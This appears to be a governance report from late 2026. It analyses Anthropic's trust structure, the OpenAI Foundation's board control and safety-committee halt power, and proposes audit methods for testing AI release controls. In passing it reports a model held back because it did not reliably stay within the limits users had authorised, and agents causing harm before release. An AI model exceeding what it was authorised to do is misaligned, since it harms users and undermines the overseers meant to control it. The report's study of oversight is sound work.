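The Trust has less control over the board than the cover implies. The cover states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who will make up a majority of the board. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, explains that the Trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders elect another three in a vote the founders control. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

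Neither the Trust nor the founders can fill a majority of seats without the other's agreement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them and might not be able to remove a majority. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, for example, they could replace their three directors with people who agreed, but they would still need a fourth vote from the seventh director or from one the founders had elected.

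The founders' place on the nominating committee depends partly on the Trust. Stock exchanges normally expect a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has so much power over the board, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's formal control over the board thus helps a founder influence the one seat that would give the Trust a majority.

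The prospectus also denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI noted, and they still cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The founders' control will eventually lapse. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so that a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once. If someone who does not share Anthropic's mission obtains the Class T share, the directors will still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

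### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Other accounts of who can override it disagree, largely because they describe different documents. The 2024 certificate allowed an override by the two routes above. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June, Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's but does not resolve the tension between mission and profit, and the key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the arrangement. loops found nothing in the September 2026 certificate that would let other shareholders override the Trust, since converting the Class T share required the Trust's consent, but presumed that the Trust Agreement contained such a power. loops also expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before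 the listing, so that reading may already be out of date.

Mowshowitz's reading is the only one of these that covers the new share classes. If the rule from November 2025 still applied, and changing the Trust took 85 per cent of all votes, the founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9, or about 70 per cent of the votes that other shares carry. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these, but employees' Class E shares would add nothing unless the rule specifically counted them. Mowshowitz can therefore be right only if the new rule differs from the old one, for example by requiring separate approval from Class F and Class E.

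A rule of that kind is plausible. The first route in 2024 required separate votes from several groups, including the founders, and the groups of preferred shareholders do not appear among the five new classes. The Class E shares must also have some purpose, and Popular AI describes them as voting on specified protections. But the size of the employee vote is unconfirmed, as is whether the directors or trustees must also agree, so the exact vote needed to amend or remove the Trust today is not yet known. The prospectus cover refers readers to its "Description of Capital Stock" for the details, and Delaware will hold the certificate that created the new classes.

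If Mowshowitz is right, the case for the failsafe is weaker. Anthropic and its lawyers defended it in 2023 as a way for shareholders to correct trustees who went wrong. But if those shareholders are founders and employees, the people who can remove the Trust include the managers its directors are supposed to supervise. Trustees who know this may avoid confrontation, so the removal power could restrain them even if never used.

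The employees might still protect the Trust by refusing to vote with the founders. According to Mowshowitz, they receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people who have given up the most money get the most votes. However, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, employees sided with him. Class E expires when Class F does, and the founders and employees would then lose this override. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

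### Has the Trust changed a decision?

The Trust's documented acts are its appointments. These have given its directors some influence over safety, as Anthropic's 2023 design intended, because by loops's count both members of the safety and risk committee hold seats that the Trust fills. But there is no public report that the trustees have removed a director, or that Anthropic has delayed or changed a model because of them. Nor is there a public report of the Trust refusing a risk report or asking for an outside review, as the company's safety policy allows.

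As with Calder's committee, the trustees may have changed managers' minds in private, or they may have had no effect. A log of the trustees' requests for information, with the date of each request and whether the company granted it, would help distinguish the two. Anthropic could publish the log without revealing the documents' contents.

The choice of trustees also affects how they are likely to use their power. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, left the Trust in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, left four months later. Stein-Perlman was concerned that the Trust had replaced neither by the summer of 2024. In 2026 Mowshowitz still regarded the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, which also include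 national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the 2023 arrangements the trustees choose their own successors, so their mix of expertise could change without any amendment.

Anthropic has listed its shares, and Gadinis expects the listing to lead the company to disclose more, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their confidence. Securities law also punishes false statements in a prospectus, which makes the October filing better evidence than the 2023 announcement, but the filing is mainly evidence of who holds which powers. A professor at Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

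### The record in December 2026

The record below uses three labels. "Confirmed" means a legal filing, or an identified reader's account of one, supports the entry. "Disputed" means accounts of the documents conflict or the headline claim goes further than the details support. "Undisclosed" means the answer was not public as of the last reported check.

The Trust Agreement has the last label because loops found that it had not been published as of 7 October. loops thought Anthropic might release it during the listing, but it is unconfirmed whether the company filed it as an exhibit to the prospectus. The SEC's website lists every exhibit, so it is the first place to check when updating this record.

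| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Confirmed |
| Choice of trustees | Trustees elect their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the directors and chief executive. Any further rules are in the Trust Agreement | Undisclosed |
| Power over three seats | The Trust elects and removes three of seven directors by itself | Confirmed |
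| Power over a majority | The Trust nominates a fourth director, but needs the nominating committee's consent | Disputed |
| Limits | No authority over daily management or strategy, and no direct power to dismiss the chief executive | Confirmed |
| Public instrument | Certificate of incorporation, available from Delaware | Confirmed |
| Trust Agreement | Unpublished on 7 October 2026 | Undisclosed |
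| Voting Agreement | Unpublished on 7 October 2026; may restrict how the Trust votes | Undisclosed |
| In force from | Right to elect three of five directors from November 2024 | Confirmed |
| Override in the 2024 certificate | Either of two shareholder routes, plus 75 per cent of the board | Confirmed |
| Override since the listing | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading; exact vote unconfirmed | Disputed |
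| Use of the power to appoint | Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, with Liddell inferred | Confirmed |
| Decisions changed by the trustees | No public example | Undisclosed |
| Next check | The exhibit list and the certificate in force since the listing | Due now |

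## Worked example: the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

No public report shows Anthropic's trustees removing anyone from office, whereas the nonprofit that controls OpenAI removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Two state attorneys general have since negotiated new terms for the nonprofit's control, so outsiders can study how the old arrangement worked when it was tested and read the new terms in detail.

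### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for its research. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and by 21 November he had his job back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

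The directors' account of why they dismissed Altman is largely about whether they were kept informed. In 2026 a jury heard video testimony from one of them, Tasha McCauley, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's turn towards profit. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said, according to Courthouse News. The company's account relies on an independent review, which found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Both accounts can be true, since directors who doubt what their chief executive tells them, about safety or anything else, have lost trust in him. Musk's lawyers used McCauley's testimony to argue that Altman prevented the nonprofit's board from pursuing its mission. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates*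 (2026).

The dismissal took effect at once, and no court or shareholder vote reversed it. The directors reinstated Altman because OpenAI could hardly continue without its staff and its investors' money. The governing documents had correctly shown that the board could dismiss Altman, but not that staff and investors could make it reverse the decision.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model. Employees were defending a leader whose removal the board had barely explained. They might have accepted a two-month release delay if they had seen the test results behind it. But McCauley's complaint applies to models as much as to chief executives. The directors had formal authority but doubted that they knew enough to use it well.

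### From the old structure to the new one

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four leaders. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

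That December OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which a new public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would concentrate on charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, both reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted. OpenAI changed the plan, and the restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

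Delaware set out its conditions in a statement of no objection, and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone. California's attorney general was "expressly and solely relying upon" information and representations that OpenAI had said were accurate. This wording protects the state if OpenAI withheld something, but it makes the memorandum better evidence of what OpenAI promised than of what was already true inside the company.

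### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove directors, but so can shareholders, by a two-thirds vote, under a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee. Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months. Some summaries, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, described both appointment and removal as the Foundation's alone.

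The Foundation's ordinary shares help protect the directors it chooses from removal by other shareholders. It held 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote and the two-thirds threshold counts all shares, the other shareholders would need about 90 per cent of their own votes (66.7 out of 74) to remove a director the Foundation supported. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that a large fundraising round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22 per cent, which would lower the figure to 86 per cent. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and keep its Class N rights. It would then lose this protection, but it would still choose every replacement, and shareholders could remove only three of the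 company's nine directors in a year.

Anyone can order the certificate from Delaware to check these rights, and OpenAI announces changes to its board. It is harder to check compliance with the clause that requires the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells material assets or creates other shares that can elect directors. Those approvals are private unless OpenAI publishes them. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, and an outsider would probably learn of this only afterwards.

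### What the directors may consider

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The same duty covers every decision of the Safety and Security Committee. This duty is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

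An outsider can confirm that the rule is in the certificate, but Bracy, whose coalition opposed the restructuring, noted that the certificate does not define "safety and security decisions". A decision about a launch date might qualify, or the company might treat it as a commercial matter until the committee objects. Compliance also depends on what directors considered, and the best evidence of that would be the papers they read and the minutes they kept at the time. The attorneys general can seek these records in an investigation. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged them to require such records for important decisions.

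In its 2026 review the coalition rated this clause "potentially noncompliant", citing the year's security incidents. That rating is a good reason to ask for the minutes, but it is not strong evidence of a breach, because incidents can happen even when directors consider only the mission. The Foundation's finances are another reason to investigate. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could make the Foundation favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

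### The power to halt a release

The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. Under the memorandum, it can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within the company's risk thresholds. The company's safety framework describes a weaker role, in which the committee oversees management's decisions on releases. It predates the restructuring, so staff who follow it will find no mention of the committee's explicit power to halt releases.

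The memorandum also tries to solve the problem McCauley described. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the directors regularly receive, along with any additional safety and security information shared with them. These rights do not help if managers also keep something from the board.

Two unpublished documents determine how far the halt power extends. One is a written consent, adopted by the nonprofit's board on 15 September 2024, that sets out the committee's authority. The other is a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has to give the contract and any material amendment to California's attorney general, so that office can check the contract's terms, although the public cannot.

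The difference matters most for training and internal use. The memorandum describes halting only for model releases. The committee might also be able to stop a training run by requiring a halt as a safety measure or by withholding approval under the contract, but an outsider can't confirm either without the text. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a few paragraphs of it.

### Notice to the attorneys general

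The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how far ahead.

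Three weeks' notice would give a state time to ask questions or go to court, but the state would still need legal grounds to stop the change. Only the attorneys general and OpenAI know whether notice has been given, since no public register lists such notices. An outsider could compare successive certificates filed in Delaware, spot a reduction in the Class N rights, and ask the attorney general whether OpenAI had given notice. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a change to the committee's contract, which is private.

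### A second director with one loyalty

The Foundation had until late October 2026 to have at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. This is the easiest of the main commitments to check, because anyone can compare the membership of the two boards. The Foundation met the commitment on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who left Anthropic's trust in 2024.

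California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and in *Our structure*, OpenAI had expected an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, so no director gave up a second role. The appointment doesn't fit California's wording neatly, but it clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which asks only for two directors who serve on the Foundation's board alone.

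Several of the remaining commitments are harder to check from outside.

| Commitment | Evidence that would settle it | Who can see it | Not For Private Gain's rating in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most company directors are independent | Their business interests, and the board's reasons for calling each one independent | Some interests are public; the reasons are not | Potentially noncompliant |
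| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The services agreement and a list of staff assigned to oversight | The company and the Foundation | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | The report | Anyone, once OpenAI publishes it | To be determined |
| Leaders meet California's officials regularly | Agendas and attendance lists | The attorney general's office and OpenAI | Presumed compliant |

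The coalition rated 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because nothing suggested a breach. Anyone can check two of the five, the location of the headquarters and the publication of the company's charter. Even experienced lawyers who followed the agreement for a year could therefore only presume compliance with much of it.

### The first year under the agreements

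In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that buys OpenAI's services. With Christiano, the Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them also direct the company, so the power to remove the company's directors is held mostly by those directors themselves.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because the directors in 2023 doubted that they knew what was happening, and people who sit on the company's board see more of its papers. But Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers, which gives them information without making them responsible to its shareholders. The Foundation could extend the same arrangement to other directors. Tax scholar Ellen Aprill thought the final terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker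 that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He is not an obvious choice for a member who would approve OpenAI's decisions without scrutiny. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 15 per cent within three years and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement, and that people should judge developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

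The committee's response to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, is difficult to judge by that standard. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public information about whether the committee had heard of earlier warning signs or had any say in the decisions to continue testing. The committee may have asked hard questions in private, or learned of the problem when the public did. California's attorney general is investigating and could find out.

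There is also no public evidence that the committee has the staff to conduct its own inquiry. Its members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description reflects where the engineers work, but it omits that the Foundation exists partly to overrule them.

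In September OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's head of safety systems and did not mention the committee. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a release, but managers could have made it on their own. In October three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed a protest to the committee and two other bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI maintained they had mishandled sensitive information.

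### Is the control illusory?

When the restructuring closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". His objection is about whether the Foundation uses its control, so it would apply even if the legal terms were perfect.

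On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is much better evidence than a statement on a website, because Kolter was under oath and the other side had every reason to challenge him. But the testimony also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Kolter did not identify the models or the dates, so the delays could have happened before the new contract of October 2025. A request that meets no resistance also does not show whether an order would prevail over managers who objected. A fair conclusion is that the committee has influenced releases, but its power to compel a delay has not been tested in public.

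The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It accepted that Christiano's appointment fulfilled the commitment, but found the timing closer to public relations than good governance. Its strongest evidence concerns the directors' finances. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director held personal stakes. Such interests make independent minutes more important, though they do not prove that anyone made a bad safety decision.

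The card's safety grade is less well supported. The card lists the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as one of four teams that OpenAI dissolved. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The card also criticises OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, but Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with the commitment to keep the nonprofit's mission unchanged after the restructuring.

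Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" in 2025, which seems to contradict these critics, but it was comparing the outcome with the December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder without control. The coalition considered the result a significant downgrade from the structure before 2025, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern any artificial general intelligence that OpenAI builds. By September 2026 the coalition saw warning signs that the Foundation was not exercising the oversight that the agreements intended. This is consistent with its 2025 assessment, which was about the terms of the agreements rather than how the Foundation used them.

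OpenAI describes its structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. There is a case for this on paper. The Foundation fills every board seat, whereas Anthropic's trust cannot fill a majority by itself, and no public document gives the trust an explicit power to halt a release. In practice, the Foundation's advantage depends on whether the nine directors who sit on both boards would ever use its powers against the company.

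### The record of the halt power in December 2026

This section uses the same status labels as the record for Anthropic's trust, but here sworn testimony also counts as confirmation that the witness gave that account.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, chaired by Zico Kolter | Confirmed |
| Power | To require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if risk thresholds permit it | Confirmed |
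| Object: release | Models and AI systems | Confirmed |
| Object: training and internal use | Depends on the private contract | Undisclosed |
| Condition | The committee's voting rules are not public | Undisclosed |
| Public instruments | California memorandum, paragraphs 9 to 11 (27 October 2025); Delaware statement of no objection (28 October 2025) | Confirmed |
| Private instruments | Board consent of 15 September 2024; contract between the Foundation and the company | Undisclosed |
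| In force until | No end date. Ending the memorandum takes the written consent of both OpenAI and California | Confirmed |
| Legal overrides | The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority, with advance notice to California of material changes. Shareholders can remove company directors, but this does not remove anyone from the committee | Confirmed |
| Practical override | Pressure from staff and investors, which reversed the dismissal of November 2023. Untested against a halt | Disputed |
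| Asserted by | OpenAI, in a signed agreement. California relied on OpenAI's information | Confirmed |
| Use: delays | Two formal requests, according to Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026 | Confirmed |
| Use: details | Models, dates and reasons for both delays | Undisclosed |
| Use: a halt over managers' objections | No public example | Undisclosed |
| Role in the July 2026 incident | OpenAI says the committee will oversee the investigation. Any earlier role is unknown | Undisclosed |
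| Next check | OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, then the certificate and contract when the company lists its shares | Due now |

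## Testing whether the control works in practice

The best public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee uses its power is one witness's account of two delays. Financial auditors face a similar problem. A company may require two managers to sign every large payment, but an auditor cannot tell from the rule whether they do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets out in *AS 2201* how they must test such rules.

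The standard separates a control's design effectiveness from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as written. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out as written. A rule that every release needs a committee's approval may be well designed but widely ignored. Staff can also perfectly follow a badly designed rule, such as one that requires the committee's approval a week after the release.

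The PCAOB wrote the standard for controls over financial reporting, so it fits AI releases imperfectly. For example, auditors give their opinion on the controls as of one date, so they can often skip an old control if the company replaced it early enough for them to test the new one. An examiner of AI releases should test the old control too, because customers may still be using models released under it.

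### Walking one release through the company

Calder's control can be stated as a rule that no model is released without committee approval. The examiner first tests the design by asking what could go wrong even if everyone obeyed the charter. The record of the committee's authority already suggests one problem, because the charter covers only new public releases. A manager who wants to avoid the committee therefore has a reason to call a new model an update.

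Auditors often test a control's design with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin until it appears in the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff. At Calder, the examiner might follow the model that the committee objected to in March 2026.

1. The engineers finish training, and the model registry, a database of the company's models, gives the new version an identifying code.
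2. The testing team checks that version for dangerous capabilities.
3. A manager summarises the results for the committee.
4. The committee votes, and the company secretary emails the result to the engineers.
5. An engineer enters the command that makes the model available to customers.

The examiner questions the person responsible for each step, including about situations that have never arisen. Suppose the examiner asks the engineer at step 5 what would happen if the email did not arrive, and the engineer says the product manager would decide. The release software accepts the command from any of six engineers, with or without a vote, so the control depends on six people remembering it. This is a weakness even if they have never forgotten. The PCAOB similarly judges the severity of a weakness by the possibility of failure and the size of the potential damage, whether or not an error has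 occurred.

The examiner should also compare the model's identifying codes at each step. Calder's engineers retrained this model for two months after the committee objected, so the March test results are for a version that no customer has used. If nobody repeated the tests, the committee approved the retrained model based on results from the earlier version.

### Comparing the vote with the release

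To test whether the control operates, the examiner needs evidence of what people did. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control independently. An auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective from asking staff alone.

Calder has approved only eleven releases, so the examiner can inspect all of them. The examiner should take the time of each release from the log of the first request by an outside user, because a company may announce a model weeks after some customers start using it. The examiner should also convert every time to one time zone, since a 6 p.m. vote in California happens the next day in London.

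| Model | Test results reached members | Vote | First outside use | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 March 2025, 10:00 | 10 March 2025, 15:00 | 12 March 2025, 09:00 | Calder followed the rule |
| F | 8 September 2025, 09:00 | 15 September 2025, 16:00 | 6 September 2025, 11:00 | A large customer had a preview nine days before the vote |
| H | 19 January 2026, 09:40 | 19 January 2026, 10:00 | 20 January 2026, 09:00 | The vote came first, but members had the results for only 20 minutes |

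Model F breaks the rule if a preview is a "public release", a term the charter does not define. The examiner should report this as a design gap, since Calder could give any number of customers a "preview". Model H complies with the rule, but three directors can hardly have formed their own view of the test results in 20 minutes. Because of Model H, Calder also could not truthfully claim that members had the results at least five days before every vote.

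Calder might be unable to find the evidence for one of its approvals. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should ordinarily treat an item they cannot test as a breach. Otherwise, a company could improve its test results by losing documents.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose another developer requires approval for every update as well as every new model, and makes 300 such decisions a year. The examiner would probably test a random sample. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A bad process can therefore produce a clean sample by luck. To allow for this, the examiner chooses a confidence level *C* and finds the breach rate at which a clean sample would have a chance of only 1 − *C*:

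(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*, so *p* = 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*)

If a sample of 25 decisions contains no breaches, the upper limit on the breach rate at 90 per cent confidence, *p*, is 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or 8.8 per cent. If the true breach rate were higher, a sample of 25 would contain at least one breach more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Clean decisions | Highest breach rate consistent with them, at 90% confidence | At 95% confidence |
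|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32% | 39% |
| 11 | 19% | 24% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |

The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who will tolerate a breach rate of 5 per cent. A sample of 60 with no breaches may be good enough, but a sample with two or more may not be. A single breach in 60 raises the highest breach rate consistent with the sample from 3.8 to 6.3 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that they typically plan for no breaches. Their samples ranged from 22 items, for a tolerable rate of 10 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, to 59, for 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The formula gives the same sizes.

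The formula applies only if the examiner chose the decisions at random, the process stayed the same throughout the period, and the examiner can recognise every breach. The breach rate an examiner should tolerate depends on what the control protects. Auditors may accept that one invoice in 20 lacks a signature, but few people would accept the same failure rate in controls on models that might help someone build a weapon.

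Calder makes too few releases for this method to give much assurance. If it makes six a year and the examiner checks them all, the result for that year has no sampling error. But a customer also wants to know about next year, and as a sample of how the process behaves, six clean releases are consistent with a breach rate of 32 per cent. Collecting 60 releases would take ten years, and Calder would probably change the process several times in that time.

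The examiner therefore needs other evidence. Calder could change its release software to refuse any model without the committee's digital approval, and the examiner could try to release a harmless dummy model without that approval. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company controls its software well. A refused dummy release is good evidence only if the examiner also checks who can change the software or switch off the block, and whether anyone did so during the year.

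A drill can test whether the committee can stop a model already in use. The committee orders Calder to withdraw a model, and the examiner measures how long each of the two data centres takes to stop answering requests. If one stops in 20 minutes and the other takes nine hours because the engineer on duty has never heard of the committee, Calder has found a weakness that signed approvals would not have revealed.

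### Releases that nobody listed

The examiner has so far tested only the releases that Calder recorded. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, they can start with shipping documents, because goods leave the warehouse whether or not anyone records the sale. An examiner of AI releases should similarly start with evidence that selling a model produces, such as price lists, customer invoices and logs of requests, and then look for the matching approvals.

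Calder's price list has two more new models than the committee approved. One might be an old model with a new name, and the other a model that engineers retrained extensively and managers classed as an update. If so, Calder may have complied with its charter in both cases, but customers who believed that no new model could go on sale without a vote were wrong.

The examiner should also work in the other direction, from approvals to releases. An approval with no matching release might mean that Calder abandoned the model, or released it under another name or to only one customer.

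### Models that never reached the market

A list of released models leaves out the ones the committee stopped, but the model registry can help identify them. Suppose it lists sixteen models that reached final testing. The committee approved eleven, managers sold one as an update, and four never went on sale. The examiner asks the engineers and committee members separately why Calder dropped each of the four. Three may have been too expensive to run. Managers may have given up on the fourth because the committee's chair phoned to ask for more tests.

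That telephone call was effectively a refusal, though it would not appear in the vote count. The March objection had a similar effect. In each case, the examiner should look for a message or a change of plan from the time, since managers who dropped a model for commercial reasons might later credit the committee.

If the examiner finds no such cases, an outside expert could repeat the control by reading the papers for several past decisions, without knowing the results, and deciding what to do about each model. If the expert would have refused three of eleven models, the committee should be able to explain why it disagreed, though the disagreement would not prove the committee wrong.

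### Internal use and computing records

A model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Yet *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found that current external assurance largely does not cover the risks from companies' own use of unreleased models. Calder's charter does not require approval for internal use, but the examiner can still find out which models the staff use and who allowed it.

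| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Versions that engineers trained and saved | Versions that nobody registered |
| Access logs | The first use of each model by staff or AI agents | Use on machines without logging |
| Release software | Commands that made a model available | Files that someone copied by hand |
| Data-centre invoices | Computing time that Calder paid for | Its purpose |

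Each of these records has gaps, but comparing them can reveal activity that one of them misses. Suppose Calder rents 20,000 AI chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. Its records show 8.1 million for registered training jobs, 4.2 million for customers' requests and 1.2 million for staff use. Idle time and repairs took another 0.6 million, which leaves 0.3 million unexplained.

The difference is only 2 per cent of the total, but it is enough to run 10,000 chips for 30 hours. A developer might use that much to retrain an existing model, so the examiner should ask what each unexplained block of time was for. The data centres' invoices are useful because Calder's engineers cannot edit them.

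If Calder refuses to show its access logs, the examiner cannot draw a conclusion about internal use. The PCAOB requires an auditor who faces such a restriction to disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

### What chips and cryptography could add

Invoices show how much computing time Calder bought, and Calder's own records describe what it did with that time. Sensors, special chips and cryptographic methods could check those descriptions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-based methods of governing AI, and these three types are among the most useful to an examiner.

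| Method | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own machines |
| Monitoring a data centre's electricity use | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing can resemble AI training |
| Inspecting a data centre in person | Usable now | Inspectors cannot be there all the time |
| Chips that certify which software they ran | Needs research | Existing systems did not yet cover jobs spread across many chips |
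| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | Needs research | About 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely |
| Replaying parts of a training run from saved snapshots | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |

Most of the methods that are ready show that a large computation took place, but not which model it produced. An examiner could still use them now to check the total in Calder's computing records.

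Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025), considered the harder case of governments that distrust each other. They concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They were more optimistic about devices outside the chips, which might take only months to design and install, than about new features inside them, which would take years.

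In one of their schemes, the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment to the code and data in each computation, which works like the hash of Calder's minutes. The two sides also build a neutral data centre that neither can use to see the other's secrets. The company reveals the real data there, and a program checks that it matches the commitment and that the computation followed the rules. Calder could use a scheme like this to show that a training job was the one it had registered, without giving the examiner a copy of the model.

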